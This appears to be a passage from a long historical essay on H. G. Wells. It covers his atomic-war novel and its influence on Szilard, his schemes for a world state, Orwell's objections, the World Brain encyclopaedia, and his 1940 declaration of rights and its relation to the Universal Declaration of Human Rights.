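A real nuclear weapon releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. The layers in Wells's bomb set one another off, a little like a chain reaction, but he knew nothing of neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, so he made the energy release depend on the explosive's half-life. He was better at predicting the consequences. In his story, two men in one aeroplane can wreck a capital, and the bombed ground is still radioactive long afterwards. Any small band of malcontents can also make the weapon, so governments lose control of it. In reality, small groups have not built nuclear weapons, because producing the uranium or plutonium has so far taken the resources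 of a state.

The Central Europeans destroy the Allied headquarters in Paris, a French airman bombs Berlin within hours, and more bombs break the Dutch dykes and flood the land behind them. Governments elsewhere panic and strike first, and by the spring of 1959 nearly two hundred bomb craters are burning across the world. Leblanc, the French ambassador in Washington, persuades ninety-three rulers, ministers and other eminent people to meet in a mountain meadow above Brissago, on Lake Maggiore. The young King Egbert of England gives up his crown, the others follow him, and they proclaim a world republic and begin seizing all the Carolinum.

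On the way up the mountain, Egbert's secretary asks him about elections and the consent of the governed. The king replies that the governed "will show their consent by silence". This leaves open the question of who would control the controllers, because people whose government owns every atomic bomb have reason to keep quiet even if they do not consent.

### What Szilard took from the novel

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences*, which his widow and a colleague edited from tape recordings, that the novel had impressed him greatly but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". He was not working in nuclear physics, and the novel did not start him wondering whether such things could happen. But New World Encyclopedia's *Leó Szilárd* repeats the popular story that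 the book inspired him to be the first scientist to examine seriously how nuclear weapons could work.

In September 1933, Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, read in a newspaper that Rutherford had dismissed talk of industrial-scale atomic power as moonshine. He later recalled that this set him thinking, and that as he crossed the road at Southampton Row he saw a possible way to produce it. If a neutron could split an atom of some element and the atom gave off two neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, and the reaction would keep itself going in a large enough mass.

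Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. His correspondence with the General Electric Company (1934), a British electrical firm, gives some support from the time. On 17 March 1934 he sent Wells's novel to the firm's head, Sir Hugo Hirst, recommending the first three paragraphs of the chapter on atomic energy and calling the other parts of the book rather boring. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, but he added that the writers' forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'. The letter shows that the novel was on his mind within six months of his idea, but it does not prove that the novel gave him the idea, and he did not mention bombs to Hirst.

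Szilard's recollections date from more than twenty-five years later and contain small slips. He credited Wells with predicting the right year, 1933, for the discovery of artificial radioactivity, though Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced it early in 1934. But he had no obvious reason to play down the novel's part, since he readily admitted its influence on what he did next. By December 1938 he had failed to find an element that would work, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium. Szilard then felt that "all the things which H. G. Wells had predicted appeared suddenly real", and he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

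### The League and *The Outline of History*

The First World War began a few months after the novel came out. Wells supported it in articles collected as *The War That Will End War* (1914), arguing that the defeat of German militarism would make disarmament and a lasting settlement possible. In 1918 he worked for a time in the government's propaganda office and wrote *In the Fourth Year*, which called for a league of nations that could control armaments and overrule its members.

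The governments that drew up the League's constitution would themselves have had to give up power, and they gave up very little. The League had no army, most of its important decisions needed a unanimous vote, and the United States never joined. In the 1921 preface to his novel, Wells compared the "frank and honourable gathering" at Brissago with this "poor little League" making "impotent gestures" in Geneva. He concluded that the disaster had been either too small or too slow to shock people into unity. This explanation is weak because it fits any disaster that fails to produce a world state.

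In the novel, Wells had also blamed the cheering crowds of wartime London on bad schooling, which he could do something about. He thought nobody had taught these people to see themselves as citizens of anything larger than their country, so they were easily made suspicious of foreigners. If schools and popular histories had taught people to be patriots, a different history might teach them to be citizens of the world. Wells wrote one in little more than a year, with specialists to correct him. *The Outline of History* (1920) runs from the formation of the Earth to the world state he hoped would come next, and it includes the sentence "Human history becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe."

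The book sold some two million copies. Many young readers already looked to Wells for guidance. The historian Edward Mead Earle, in *H. G. Wells, British Patriot in Search of a World State* (1950), thought that only Shaw among writers and Woodrow Wilson among public men came near him in winning over the generation that grew up between 1910 and 1920. But readers could enjoy his history without changing their politics. Wells stood for Parliament in 1922 and 1923 as the Labour candidate for London University, where all the voters were graduates, and came last both times.

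### The Open Conspiracy and the men in power

Wells's next plan, set out in *The Open Conspiracy* (1928), did not rely on Parliament. He proposed a public, voluntary movement of people whose work society already depended on, such as scientists, bankers, manufacturers and teachers. They would treat existing governments as provisional, resist being drawn into wars, and work to put credit, transport and basic industries under a world directorate. They would also support a minimum standard of freedom and welfare for everyone. Wells wanted no central headquarters. Small groups would form wherever people agreed with the aims and gradually take over the functions of the state.

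*Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), records that Szilard read the tract in Berlin in the year it came out, so he knew Wells's politics before he read the atomic novel. A few groups formed in Britain in the 1930s, but they remained small. As with the New Republic, Wells did not explain why bankers and manufacturers, who had competitors and shareholders to consider, would put a world directorate first. He also gave everyone else little to do. City Journal's *The Godfather of American Liberalism*, a hostile essay, describes his "revolt of the competent" as a revolt against the ordinary lives of workers, clerks and small businessmen. That description is unfair given that Wells promised welfare for all, but it is accurate about who would be in charge.

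Wells's impatience showed in 1932, when he told a Liberal summer school in Oxford that he wanted "Liberal Fascisti" and "enlightened Nazis". The historian Philip Coupland argues in *H. G. Wells's "Liberal Fascism"* (2000) that Wells wanted an authoritarian elite to create a liberal utopia and never resolved the tension between the two, though he rejected the actual British fascists. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), a dictatorship of airmen and technicians unites the world, suppresses its opponents for most of a century and then gives up power. Wells's answer to the question of who controls the controllers therefore depended on dictators recognising when to give up power.

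Meanwhile, Wells tried to convert people who already had power. In Moscow in October 1920, he suggested to Lenin that education might transform capitalism without a revolution, and Lenin replied that the capitalists had to go first. Wells met Franklin Roosevelt in Washington in May 1934 and Stalin in Moscow that July. He believed that the two leaders were approaching a planned economy from opposite directions, and he suggested to Stalin that engineers and other technical people could lead the change. Stalin replied that engineers did as their employers told them, and that nobody could remake the world without political power. Stalin had already put many engineers on trial, but Wells wrote in his autobiography that he had "never met a man more candid, fair and honest".

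In 1902 Wells told the Royal Institution that history would have gone much the same way if Napoleon had been swapped for another baby at birth. His later efforts with Roosevelt and Stalin are hard to explain if he still believed that.

### Orwell's objection

Early in 1941 Wells wrote in a series of newspaper articles that Germany had used up most of its air power and that Hitler no longer had the means for a major attack on Britain. By the summer the German army had overrun the Balkans and invaded Russia. Orwell (1941), in *Wells, Hitler and the World State*, an essay for the magazine *Horizon*, quoted the articles and asked how anyone so intelligent could be so wrong.

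George Orwell, then thirty-eight, agreed that a world state was desirable and thought that most sensible people had agreed for decades. But these people had no power, he wrote, and none of the five great military powers would submit to a world state. Millions of Germans would fight for Hitler, whereas hardly anyone would "shed a pint of blood" for Wells's reasonable world. He argued that patriotism had kept Britain going through the past year, and that the Russians were fighting mainly for Holy Russia. In his view, Wells had always put science, order and aeroplanes on one side and war, nationalism and religion on the other, but Nazi Germany was using science, planning and aeroplanes to serve ideas "appropriate to the Stone Age". Orwell concluded that Wells was "too sane to understand the modern world". *George Orwell’s Dystopian Socialism* reads this as part of a wider warning that giving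 up heroic feeling was dangerous in the face of Nazism.

The essay soured Orwell's new acquaintance with Wells. Orwell had supper with Wells that April and they got on well enough, according to Kultura Press' *Orwell's row with Wells* (2023), which draws on a letter by their friend Inez Holden. Orwell's wife invited Wells back, but the essay came out before the dinner, and the two men quarrelled that evening. The next year Orwell said in a broadcast that Wells believed science could put the world right. Wells wrote to him, "I don't say that at all. Read my early works, you shit."

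The early works support him. Moreau is a scientist and a torturer, and the rulers in *When the Sleeper Wakes* use advanced machinery to keep the poor in their place. Wells had also written about nationalism. In *Anticipations* he predicted that patriotism would push competing parties towards war, and in *The World Set Free* he described the ambition to dominate other nations as a parasite in the human brain. But he thought of it as an infection that people caught from bad teaching, and he expected better education to cure it. The evidence in 1941 favoured Orwell's view that nationalism went much deeper.

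If Orwell was right, Wells's third premise becomes stronger and a world state less likely, because states whose people feel like this will go on fighting. Wells needed a way for governments to give up power without asking their people to stop loving their countries, and he had begun to look for one in his later work. In *Building Cosmopolis*, John S. Partington (2003) finds him moving towards separate world authorities for particular tasks, so that governments could hand over one function at a time. Orwell had noticed that Wells had become especially keen on world control of air power, and asked how anyone was to get it.

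Governments have sometimes pooled some of their powers. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries agreed to put their coal and steel under a joint authority, partly to make another war between them impossible. But they did so under American protection and after Germany's defeat, which is consistent with Orwell's earlier point that somebody would have to get rid of Hitler first.

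## What did Wells do as a public figure in his last years?

At sixty-six, Wells was still looking for someone to build the world state. In *Wanted* (Wells, 1932), a radio talk at the end of a BBC programme on communications, he asked listeners for something much smaller, professors of foresight. Papers Past's *Is It War?*, a New Zealand newspaper report from January 1933, gives long extracts from the talk.

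### Professors of foresight

Wells pointed out that thousands of professors and hundreds of thousands of students studied the records of the past, while nobody worked full-time on estimating the effects of new inventions. His main example was the motor car. He thought people at the start of the century ought to have seen that it would get cheaper, take traffic from the railways, spread out the population and congest the towns. Yet nobody improved the roads until they were full or adapted the railways until they were bankrupt. The police had still not adapted to criminals who could commit a robbery in Devonshire overnight and be in London for breakfast. He wanted whole university departments to work out such consequences and prepare for them.

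The example is odd because Wells himself had foreseen most of this in *Anticipations*, which many people had read. Britain lacked anyone with the duty of acting on such a forecast, and professors had no power to widen roads. The United States Congress came closer to creating such a role in 1972, when it set up an Office of Technology Assessment to advise its members on the effects of new technology, but it stopped funding the office in 1995.

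Wells also made two forecasts of his own. He predicted that people would soon be able to pack explosives, poison gas or incendiaries into a parcel and send it through the air to any chosen spot. German flying bombs began to hit London, where he was living, in June 1944, though their range was only about 150 miles. He also expected that within fifty years people would see and talk to friends anywhere in the world as easily as they sent telegrams. By 1982 the telephone had made talking easy, but cheap video calls came about twenty years later.

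He drew from these what he called a plain conclusion, that people must either form one world state, with one currency, one police force and one language, or live in fear of being killed by their neighbours. He had believed this for thirty years. To be more useful than Wells, professors of foresight would have to be able to reach conclusions he did not already hold, and he did not explain how they would test one another's forecasts.

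### A war beginning in 1940

The next year he published his own long forecast, *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933). In it a diplomat dreams that he is reading a history textbook from 2106. According to the textbook, a second world war begins in January 1940 in Danzig, a mainly German city on the Baltic that the peacemakers of 1919 had separated from Germany. A Polish traveller at the railway station has something stuck under his false teeth, and a young Nazi takes his grimaces for an insult and shoots him.

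The real war began on 1 September 1939, four months earlier than in the book, and a German warship fired some of the war's first shots at a Polish depot in Danzig. The place was easy to guess, since German politicians had been demanding the city back for years. The date is more impressive, but Wells was wrong about how the war would go. In the book, Poland holds Germany to a draw, the fighting lasts about ten years until everyone is exhausted, and a fever then kills half of humanity. In 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in five weeks. Wells seems to have generalized too far from the Western Front, predicting a deadlock in a campaign that the more efficient side won quickly.

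He did not treat the date as a firm prediction. Lecturing in America in the autumn of 1937, he told his audience that another great war was possible but not inevitable, and that he had "played with it imaginatively" in "a book or so and a film" (Wells, 1938, *World Brain*). The film was *Things to Come* (1936), for which he wrote the script. In 1941, in a new preface to his novel *The War in the Air*, he proposed the epitaph "I told you so. You damned fools." He had warned people that aircraft would destroy cities, but less than two years before the war he had also told them that they might well avoid it.

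### The World Brain

On 20 November 1936 Wells returned to the Royal Institution, where he had argued for an inductive future in 1902. He now thought that people already had much of the knowledge they needed, but that it did not reach anyone in power. He thought the peacemakers of 1919 had used only a tiny fraction of the political and economic wisdom then available. When Franklin Roosevelt became president and asked for expert help, he had to turn from one adviser to another because the American universities had nothing coherent ready for him.

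Many of Wells's scientific friends concluded that scientists should govern. He had thought much the same when he imagined the New Republic, but he now rejected the idea. He said that twelve scientists in a burning hotel would probably do no better than twelve clerks from the morning train. He valued scientists because each knew something different, like the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, so he wanted "science and not men of science" to rule the world. This view improves on his earlier schemes because it no longer assumes that clever people are fit to rule or that they will agree.

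Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, which he also called a World Brain, to bring scattered knowledge together. Readers would find it in homes, schools and public libraries as a row of twenty to forty volumes. These would contain a general history of the world, the main facts and ideas in every field, and references to original sources for further reading. Where experts disagreed, the volumes would print carefully chosen statements from each side. The editors would mostly select and arrange extracts and commission few new articles, because Wells saw no reason to pay an inferior writer to explain again what somebody had already explained clearly.

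He set out the work in stages:

1. A society of promoters would create a demand for the encyclopaedia and guard the idea against publishers who wanted to sell a cheap imitation.
2. Groups of authorities would list the best books and papers in their fields, perhaps ten or twenty thousand items in all.
3. A general editorial board, with a board for each department of knowledge, would obtain the copyrights and assemble the volumes.
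4. The boards would continue permanently, replacing volumes as knowledge changed, and specialists around the world would criticise the treatment of their subjects.

He chose English for the main text, although in 1901 he had thought French had the better prospects. He expected the encyclopaedia to control so much of the world's reference material that it would become a monopoly and pay for itself.

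A much larger archive on microfilm, which holds tiny photographs of pages, would support the volumes. In August 1937 Wells attended a congress on documentation in Paris with representatives of forty countries, and he was impressed by how much librarians had already done. The British Museum was filming its 4,000 books from before 1550. An inch or so of film could be copied, posted anywhere and projected on a screen, so a student in any country could study an exact replica of the rarest book at home. Copies of the whole archive could be kept in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa so that no single war could destroy it.

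Wells also wanted schools to teach a shorter version of this common knowledge. In an address to the British Association in September 1937, he allowed six hours a week for teaching facts about the world, after languages, mathematics, music and other subjects. Over ten school years of forty weeks each, that came to 2,400 hours, and he wanted schools to use all of that time for this teaching.

Wells knew the objection that people who share the same knowledge may still disagree, and he put most of it down to mental laziness. He thought human brains were much alike, and that many quarrels came from vanity or from differences in vocabulary or upbringing. An encyclopaedia that set rival statements side by side would force people to "come to terms with one another".

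Better information can settle some disputes. It would have corrected Wells's mistaken claim in 1941 that Germany had used up most of its air power. But two people can agree about how many jobs a tariff will save and how much it will raise prices, and still disagree about whether to impose it, because one works in the factory and the other buys its goods. Giving them more extracts to read will not settle that disagreement. Wells's encyclopaedia would not have been neutral in such disputes either. He admitted that it would favour a world community and press against "national delusions of grandeur", so the nationalists he most wanted to persuade would have had a reason to reject it. He hoped dictators would not notice its importance until it was too late, but Nazi students had been burning books, including his, since 1933.

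Penguin Random House's page for a recent edition of *World Brain* compares Wells's scheme to "a predigital Wikipedia". Both involve constant revision, links to sources and access from anywhere. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, whereas Wells wanted outstanding authorities to approve the contents. A reviewer quoted in NAB Amplify, a trade publication, stresses that he wanted to centralise knowledge and its distribution. The publisher also describes his encyclopaedia as free of copyright, but Wells planned to acquire copyrights and earn money from them. He expected that with a World Brain there would "hardly be an uninformed or misinformed person". The web has been a fairly good test of that hope, since billions of people can now look up almost any established fact but have not stopped believing false ones. Wells could still reply that they have access to the information without the editors or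 schools he wanted.

### The declaration of rights

When war came, Wells tried to get agreement on a much shorter text. In October 1939 he sent the newspapers a draft declaration of rights, as a statement of what Britain was fighting for. *Time* reported that he had written to the London *Times* and called the draft a "trial statement". Klug (2000), in *In the footsteps of H G Wells*, explains that Wells saw rights both as legal claims and as values that could hold a country together under threat of invasion.

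The draft begins from the idea that people come into the world through no fault of their own and jointly inherit what earlier generations have built up. Greymouth Evening Star's *British War Aims* (1939) summarises the main claims that follow:

- food, shelter and medical care throughout life, and education;
- protection for the person and for personal property;
- freedom to criticise, and the right to inspect any official record about oneself, so that there would be no secret dossiers;
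- a free choice of employment, and freedom to trade and to travel the world at one's own expense;
- protection from mutilation, sterilisation and other physical ill-treatment, with no punishment worse than death or fifteen years in prison.

The declaration's clause on sterilisation would have outlawed a policy that Wells had once favoured. He wanted the declaration to be a fundamental law for the whole world, and he thought it an advantage that it needed no new maps, constitutions or sanctions. That made it easier to support than a world state, but it gave nobody the power to enforce it, and by Wells's own argument sovereign states had no authority above them to make them comply.

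Wells and the journalist Peter Ritchie-Calder then opened the draft to public debate. The *Daily Herald* gave the subject a page every day throughout February 1940 (Moores, 2012, *From Civil Liberties to Human Rights?*). Shaw, the novelist J. B. Priestley, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the Labour leader Clement Attlee took part, and 120 local groups of Federal Union, which campaigned for a federation of democracies, sent in comments. Lord Sankey, a former Lord Chancellor, chaired the committee that revised the text, and prepared by reading every constitution and declaration of rights he could find. The committee wanted to combine the political freedoms of the French declaration of 1789 with the economic rights of the Soviet declaration of 1918. Wells made the case to a wider public in his Penguin paperback *The Rights of Man* (1940), and translators put the declaration into Russian,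 Italian, Chinese, Greek and Polish. Gandhi, Nehru and even Joseph Goebbels responded to it.

No movement followed. Ritchie-Calder thought the crowd at a packed meeting in Westminster would have cheered just as loudly for the second coming of Christ, and he soon left for a wartime job in propaganda. Wells declined to join forces with Federal Union. The National Council for Civil Liberties was the organisation best placed to take up the cause, but its secretary, Ronald Kidd, supported the debate in public while privately calling it "too woolly to serve any useful purpose".

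The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, more than two years after Wells died. Gentry and Mason (2019), in *The Invisible Man*, say it is widely held that Wells's *The Rights of Man* helped to shape the declaration, and argue that his influence on thinking about rights went well beyond that. *The people behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, from the Canadian Museum for Human Rights, credits him with greatly influencing the drafters.

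The best evidence for a direct link concerns John Humphrey, the Canadian lawyer who wrote the first draft early in 1947. Hobbins's *Rene Cassin and the Daughter of Time* lists Wells's work among the texts Humphrey studied beforehand, along with texts by the jurists Gustavo Gutierrez and Hersch Lauterpacht, the American Jewish Congress, and the American Law Institute, a body of American lawyers and judges. Glendon (2001) describes how Humphrey compiled a list of forty-eight items from this material. The French jurist René Cassin then reworked Humphrey's draft but kept much of it.

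Humphrey gave the main credit to the American Law Institute rather than Wells. The Institute's *The Statement of Essential Human Rights* (2018) quotes his memoir, in which he called the Institute's text the best he worked from and added, "I borrowed freely from it." The Institute has an interest in repeating this, but Vik (2012), in *Taming the states*, also finds that the UN commission used the text extensively. Wells was also not the first to propose international rights. *Elements of the Historical Construction of Human Rights in the First Half* of the twentieth century discusses him alongside André Mandelstam, a Russian-French jurist who wrote an international declaration in 1929.

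The texts also give reason to doubt that Wells had a large direct influence on the Universal Declaration of 1948. Like his own declaration, it includes food, housing, medical care, education and free choice of employment, but by then many people were asking for these. It leaves out his more unusual clauses, such as the right to inspect one's own file and the explicit ban on sterilisation. Humphrey had Wells's text in front of him, and the debate of 1940 probably helped to make the subject familiar in Britain. A stronger claim would require evidence that something in the Universal Declaration could only have come from Wells.

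### *Mind at the End of Its Tether*

Wells published his last book, *Mind at the End of Its Tether*, in 1945, when he was old, diabetic and in failing health. In its few dozen pages, he wrote that the end of everything people call life was "close at hand" and that there was "no way out, round, or through". The writer Gary Lachman, who quotes these lines, reads the book as a late loss of hope by a man who had always believed that something would make humanity grow up in time. Wells's illness and six years of war make this reading plausible.

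Others see a return to the views of his youth. University of Illinois Library's *Mind at the End of its Tether* (2016) connects the book with *The Time Machine* and describes a lifelong struggle between optimism and pessimism. Wells's statements in the years between support this. He ended his 1936 lecture by warning that humanity might prove to be "The great ape that was clever—but not clever enough." The next year he told his American audiences that without a World Brain he could see only social collapse, followed by either a more powerful type of man or extinction. In his 1943 BBC talk, *The Faith of a Revolutionary*, he again asked whether the species would adapt or decline into extinction.

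Wells's last book offers nearly the same alternatives. In a passage quoted by the bookseller Powell's, he wrote that man must "go steeply up or down", with the odds heavily in favour of down. If man went up, the change would be so great that the result would no longer be man. He thought that at least a small minority would probably adapt and survive. Wells had already used these biological ideas in "The Extinction of Man", so despair cannot explain where they came from, though it may explain why he became so certain. Until 1943 he had said that extinction would follow if people failed to act, but in 1945 he no longer thought that anything they did would save humanity as it was.

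He gave very little reason for the change, writing that events no longer followed one another in any order people could trust. If that were true, the method he had defended in 1902 could not work, because inferring the future from present causes requires causes to keep having their usual effects. He would also have no grounds for being sure of the end.

Wells died at his house in London on 13 August 1946, aged seventy-nine.

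### Wells among historians of extinction

Historians have recently begun to study how people came to think that humanity could die out, and Wells comes fairly late in their accounts. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) traces the idea to the Enlightenment, when naturalists learned that species could vanish and philosophers began to doubt that the universe would always contain minds. The fossil evidence and the philosophical doubts were already in print when Wells was growing up. In the 1890s he brought the idea to a large popular readership and added an unusually specific list of what might replace us.

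Émile P. Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), divides the history of ideas about extinction into periods according to what people thought could destroy humanity. Torres argues that Christian belief had long made extinction almost unthinkable, and that a new period began in the 1850s, when physicists concluded from the second law of thermodynamics that the Earth must eventually become uninhabitable. Another began after 1945, when nuclear weapons made people fear that humanity would soon destroy itself. The frozen Earth at the end of Wells's 1902 lecture fits the period that began in the 1850s. The sudden disasters in the same lecture fit it less well, because they could happen at any time. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* described atomic war thirty-one years before Hiroshima, but humanity survives it.
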